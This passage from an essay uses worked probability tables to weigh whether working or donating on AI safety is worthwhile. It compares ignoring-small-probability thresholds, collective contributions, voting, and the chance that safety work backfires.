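Wiblin offers these figures as what someone in the field might believe, and says it is completely reasonable to find them far too optimistic. He points out that the calculation contains no enormous payoff. It estimates the chance of making an AI significantly better aligned with human values, but the AI might not have caused a catastrophe even without that improvement. If there is a one in two chance that it would have caused one, each member's chance of averting a catastrophe falls to about 1 in 33,000.

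The team's 1 per cent is the most outdated input. Wiblin justified it by noting that five people would increase the field's effort by 20 per cent, which implies a field of about 25. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a later attempt at the same problem, assumes a field of 350. Five more people would increase that by 1.4 per cent, and if their effect shrinks in proportion, the 1 per cent falls to about 0.07 per cent. On the other hand, a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence in a century looks low beside the latest ESPAI, whose respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2042.

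| | Chance of superintelligence | Chance that more effort can solve the problem | Team's share of that | Team's chance | Each member's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin's figures | 10% | 30% | 1% | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 16,700 |
| Superintelligence likely | 80% | 30% | 1% | 1 in 420 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Larger field | 10% | 30% | 0.07% | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 240,000 |
| Both changes | 80% | 30% | 0.07% | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
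| A sceptic's figures | 1% | 10% | 0.01% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 50 million |

Whether these chances are small enough to ignore depends on the threshold. Under Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, a member of Wiblin's team should treat her chance of success as zero. The individual's chance falls below that threshold in every row of the table but one. Monton's threshold is 1 in 2 quadrillion. The team member's chance is about 120 billion times larger than that, so she should take it seriously, and even the chance of the sceptic's researcher is 40 million times larger. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with the philosopher Petra Kosonen, mentions an intermediate threshold of 1 in 144,768, from the mathematician Condorcet, and adds that Monton regards the choice as subjective within reason. Two reasonable people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree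 about whether the researcher is the victim of a Pascal's mugging.

Counting lives is more informative. If failure would kill all 8.3 billion people alive today, a 1 in 16,700 chance of preventing it saves about 500,000 lives in expectation, and the sceptic's 1 in 50 million chance saves 166. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, assumes that a $10,000 donation for malaria nets saves 2.5 lives, so giving that much every year for 40 years would save 100. On the sceptic's figures, a career in AI safety is therefore roughly as good as those 40 years of donations, counting only people alive today. If the sceptic cut any one of her figures by another factor of ten, donating to malaria nets would be clearly better.

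*Microdooms* instead starts with what the whole field might achieve and divides it among the people in it. If growing from 350 to 10,000 people reduced the risk by 10 percentage points, and each newcomer contributed equally, each would lower the probability of catastrophe by about 10 in a million. A model with diminishing returns gives 49 in a million. In another model, a tenth of the researchers account for 90 per cent of the reduction, so the average is 286 in a million but the median is only 31. Of these last two figures, only the average is above the threshold below which Buffon would ignore a probability.

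The post calls these models "extremely naive and simple", and they assume a baseline risk above 20 per cent. They also assume that researchers together remove 10 or 20 percentage points of it, which is most of what a critic would dispute. If the existing field removed only a tenth of a point, the average of 286 would fall to about 3. A commenter adds that other people would eventually have done some of the research, so a researcher can't claim the full value of her work.

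A higher baseline risk doesn't necessarily improve anyone's chance of reducing it. Wiblin says that solving the safety problem may turn out to be unnecessary, fairly straightforward, a close call or almost impossible. Extra work matters most if it is a close call. Someone who puts the risk at 99 per cent because she thinks the problem is almost impossible to solve has less reason to expect extra work to help than a colleague who puts it at 10 per cent and thinks solving the problem is a close call.

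### Which small probability should a person ignore?

Thornley's claim that only the chance of making a difference matters has a more formal version, which Kosonen calls the No Difference Argument. Her example is a donor with $10,000. The donor divides the possibilities according to what her gift to AI safety would do:

| Possibility | Probability | If she gives to AI safety | If she does nothing |
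|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe whatever she does | about 1 in 1,000 | catastrophe | catastrophe |
| Her gift makes the difference | 1 in 10 billion | no catastrophe | catastrophe |
| No catastrophe whatever she does | about 999 in 1,000 | no catastrophe | no catastrophe |

If she ignores probabilities as low as 1 in 10 billion, she deletes the middle row. Her gift then achieves nothing, and she should buy malaria nets. She should do the same even if the figure in the top row were 50 per cent.

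Kosonen thinks this is the strongest objection she considers, but she points out that its result depends on grouping every way of making a difference into one row. Splitting that row brings back the problem Beckstead and Thomas found with outcomes. If a 30 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe is divided into 10,000 equally likely scenarios, each falls below Buffon's threshold and is ignored. The three-row table avoids this, but Kosonen finds no principled reason to divide the possibilities that way.

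The baseline risk does matter under Beckstead and Thomas's own method, which ignores only the two ends of the ranking. A catastrophe with a 10 per cent probability is too likely to fit entirely within the ignored end, so a person using this method gives full weight to any change in its probability, even a change of 1 in 10 billion. Kosonen thinks that even an unlikely extinction might not be ignored, because some possible futures are worse than extinction.

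So defenders could keep the argument from a high p(doom) by adopting this method, but they would then have to give their wallets to Thornley's stranger. Hell has a probability of 50 per cent, far from both 0 and 100, so the tiny change he offers would count in full, and saving an expected five people from hell is easily worth a wallet.

### What governments can do

Several people who replied to Thornley thought he had misread the debate. According to one commenter, people usually bring up a high p(doom) when arguing about what society or the US government should do. The critic they are answering already accepts that strong action could reduce the risk and suspects only that the case for it relies on enormous stakes, so a high baseline risk is a good answer.

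Thornley agreed. If the risk is high, he thinks it is safe to assume that the world or the US government has a good chance of averting it. But he had mostly heard the argument from people reassuring individuals about their careers, and in that case he finds the same assumption "way too doubtful to leave implicit".

Suppose a law has a 1 in 10 chance of working, and would cut the risk by a fifth if it did. With a baseline risk of 5 per cent, the government that passes it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, ten times Buffon's threshold. That chance falls to 1 in 50 million if the baseline is one in a million. For governments, then, the survey results support much of the defenders' case, since governments can obviously regulate companies and pay for research. It is less obvious that they can do so well enough, and the commenter who raised the point admitted that this is open to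 dispute.

If a citizen who campaigns for the law has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting it passed, her chance of averting the catastrophe is 1 in 100 million, or 83 expected lives among people alive today. Another commenter is more hopeful. He finds policymakers fairly easy to reach and says that both main US parties distrust the big technology companies, so he thinks one conversation with a legislator or an aide does more than almost anything else a person could try. This is only one man's experience, but it does bear on e, the number in dispute.

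### Adding up small contributions

The same law looks like a sound investment to the government. The law wouldn't pass without campaigners, but each campaigner has only a small chance of making the difference. Similarly, in Wiblin's calculation, the team of five has a 1 in 3,300 chance, which is above Buffon's threshold, but each member has a 1 in 16,700 chance, which is below it. Wiblin had noticed in 2012 that under a fixed threshold, one person should turn down a project that a group of 100 should pursue, because the group has about 100 times the chance of the same payoff.

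One reply to Thornley changes his story to show this. In the new version, a bajillion payments like yours would together be certain to do far more good than they cost. Anyone who could authorise all of them should do so. But if someone considers them one at a time and refuses each because its chance of mattering is 1 in a bajillion, everyone goes to hell.

Kosonen gives a more realistic example. An asteroid is approaching, and many defence systems could fire at it, each at a small cost and with a tiny chance of a hit. If each has a 1 in 20,000 chance and 100,000 of them fire independently, the chance of at least one hit is over 99 per cent. But if every operator follows Buffon and ignores chances that small, nobody fires.

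Most careful safety work has this structure. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* observes that a sloppy building inspection rarely causes a disaster, but we still admire thorough inspectors. Someone could reject any good safety program by dividing it into parts small enough to fall below the threshold.

The argument works only if the contributions add up. Each asteroid defence can miss independently of the others, so firing more of them raises the chance of a hit. But the man in the alley is no more likely to be honest if a million people pay him than if one person does, so a million payments together have the same minute chance of achieving anything as a single payment. Yudkowsky makes about the same distinction. In any large effort that must either succeed or fail, each small contribution has a tiny chance of being decisive, and he would call it a Pascal's wager only if the whole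 effort had a tiny chance of success.

AI safety research probably lies between the asteroid defences and the wallets. When several teams try different methods, one can fail without the others failing, but they will all fail if no method can control a superintelligent machine.

A *Summary* of Kosonen's paper on the subject estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would cut the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. This assumes a baseline risk of only 0.1 per cent and a cut of one hundredth of it, which the summary describes as conservative. Even for a collective effort this large, the reduction is below Buffon's threshold. With ESPAI's older median of 5 per cent as the baseline, the same proportional cut would be 1 in 2,000, which is above the threshold.

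A commenter on the summary asks why the group's chance should matter to him. He can't choose what everyone else does, so the group's chance isn't a feature of any option open to him. He considers two replies. The first, that people should follow whichever rule would have the best results if everyone followed it, doesn't convince him. The second is that people who reason alike tend to choose alike, so his own choice is evidence about theirs. He thinks this makes enough difference only if he also counts the choices of similar reasoners across a vast multiverse, which he thinks is fairly likely to exist.

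Kosonen argues that the threshold fails as an objection to collective work on existential risk, whether or not there is a good way to take the group into account. If there is, the threshold doesn't rule out the work. If there isn't, anyone who ignores small chances of making a difference has to let the asteroid hit, which is a strong reason not to ignore them. This argument is convincing against a critic who relies on a threshold, but it doesn't affect one who multiplies the numbers without a threshold and finds that malaria nets save more lives.

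### How far is it like voting?

Voting is the most familiar case of a small contribution to a large result. Wiblin put the chance that one volunteer swings a US presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. He said he had never heard anyone object on principle to campaigning because the odds were low and the payoff high.

The chance of casting the decisive vote is easy to estimate. Suppose n other people vote in a two-candidate election, and your vote decides the result if they tie. If every split were equally likely, a tie would be one of n + 1 possible results, so its probability would be about 1/n. Usually you know more than that. If you are sure that one candidate's share will be between 45 and 55 per cent, and think every share in that range equally likely, only about n/10 results remain, and the chance of a tie is about 10/n. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*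 gives the same range, from 1/n to 10/n depending on how close people expect the race to be.

In a close election with 10 million voters, the chance is therefore about 1 in a million. If the better candidate would make each of 15 million inhabitants $200 better off, the expected benefit of your vote is

$3 billion × 1 / 1 million = $3,000

of which your own share is a fiftieth of a cent. In a country ten times as large, you would be a tenth as likely to decide the result, but ten times as many people would benefit, so your vote would be worth the same. Payoff inflation therefore has no effect here.

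A member of Wiblin's team has a 1 in 16,700 chance of making the difference, about 60 times this voter's chance. But voting takes an hour, and a career takes about 80,000 hours. Her chance per hour is about 1 in 1.3 billion, some 1,300 times lower than the voter's. The stakes of her work are much higher, which may more than make up for the lower chance, but people can find voting sensible without being committed to betting their working lives on similar odds. Some people who think seriously about the question would give part of their time to a long shot like this, but not all of it.

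A more important difference is that we can estimate the chance of one vote deciding an election from the number of voters, past results and how often elections are close. A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that even a one-in-a-trillion chance isn't Pascalian if it rests on a well-understood model. He applies the term to probabilities that people more or less make up, which could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

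Wiblin's own estimates suggest how imprecise the numbers are for existential risk. In 2012 he guessed that a talented person who devoted her life to averting a major global catastrophe was 10 to 100 times less likely to succeed than a campaigner was to swing an election, which put her chance between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion. His later figure for an AI researcher is between 60 and 60,000 times higher. The two estimates describe slightly different achievements, but the gap is still too wide for the later one to be trusted as much as an election forecast.

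People also have reasons to vote besides the chance of breaking a tie. Democracy needs most people to take part, and a party that wins narrowly may govern differently from one that wins easily. Research can bring partial benefits too, but someone who justifies her career by the chance of averting extinction can't count merely coming closer to averting it as a success.

Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, uses the comparison more modestly. He finds it difficult to reject mainstream work on the long-term future without also rejecting voting, seat belts and safer nuclear reactors. He thinks it is naive to say that people who do this work are victims of Pascal's mugging, and equally naive to say that preventing extinction would be the top priority even at odds of one in a quadrillion. The comparison defends projects whose odds of success are roughly as good as a voter's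 odds of deciding an election, so someone still has to estimate each project's odds.

### Work that might make things worse

Work on AI safety can increase the risk it is meant to reduce, whereas a vote for a candidate never counts against her. One commenter told Thornley that small chances of averting doom come with small chances of causing it. The commenter said that most people in the field think some respected projects are increasing the risk, but that they disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that anyone going into AI safety should consider both chances.

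*Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* quotes a speaker who worries that efforts to raise awareness of AI risk may have sped up AI progress and contributed to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. The speaker doesn't claim that this happened, or that it was clearly bad if it did. The post also quotes advice from 2020 that very good machine-learning engineers should consider working for those two companies. An engineer who followed that advice might have made the companies' systems safer or helped them build dangerous ones sooner.

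The figure that matters is therefore the net effect:

net effect = chance of averting a catastrophe − chance of causing one

Suppose a researcher accepts 1 in 16,700 as the size of her effect but isn't sure whether her work helps or harms. If her credence that it helps is q, and it would otherwise do equal harm, her expected effect is (2q − 1) / 16,700.

| Credence that the work helps | Net effect on the chance of survival | Expected lives among people alive today |
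|---|---|---|
| 60% | +1 in 83,000 | 100,000 saved |
| 51% | +1 in 830,000 | 10,000 saved |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 49% | −1 in 830,000 | 10,000 lost |
| 40% | −1 in 83,000 | 100,000 lost |

Even at 60 per cent, the net effect is only a fifth of the original figure. Near the middle of the table, lowering her credence by two percentage points turns 10,000 expected lives saved into 10,000 lost. Hardly anyone can judge the effects of a career that precisely. If she can only place q between 40 and 60 per cent, she can't use the calculation to decide whether to take the job.

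The table doesn't include the baseline risk, and she would face the same difficulty whether she put it at 10 per cent or 50 per cent. The baseline does limit what she can do, because she can avert a catastrophe only if one was going to happen, and cause one only if it wasn't. With a baseline of 10 per cent, the futures in which she could cause a catastrophe are nine times as probable as those in which she could avert one. Someone who puts the risk at 99 per cent sees only a 1 per cent chance of a future that she could spoil, so she can reasonably try things that would be reckless if she were more optimistic.

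Unlike Balfour's shopper, the researcher can look for evidence about whether her work would reduce the risk or increase it. She can ask whether a technique would also make AI systems more powerful, and whether companies would use it to justify releasing them earlier. Suppose she starts with a 50 per cent chance that her work would reduce the risk, so that going ahead without checking would save no lives in expectation. If she could first find out which effect it would have, and go ahead only if it was good, she would have a 1 in 33,000 chance of averting a catastrophe and no chance of causing one. Counting only people alive today, that would save about 250,000 lives in expectation.
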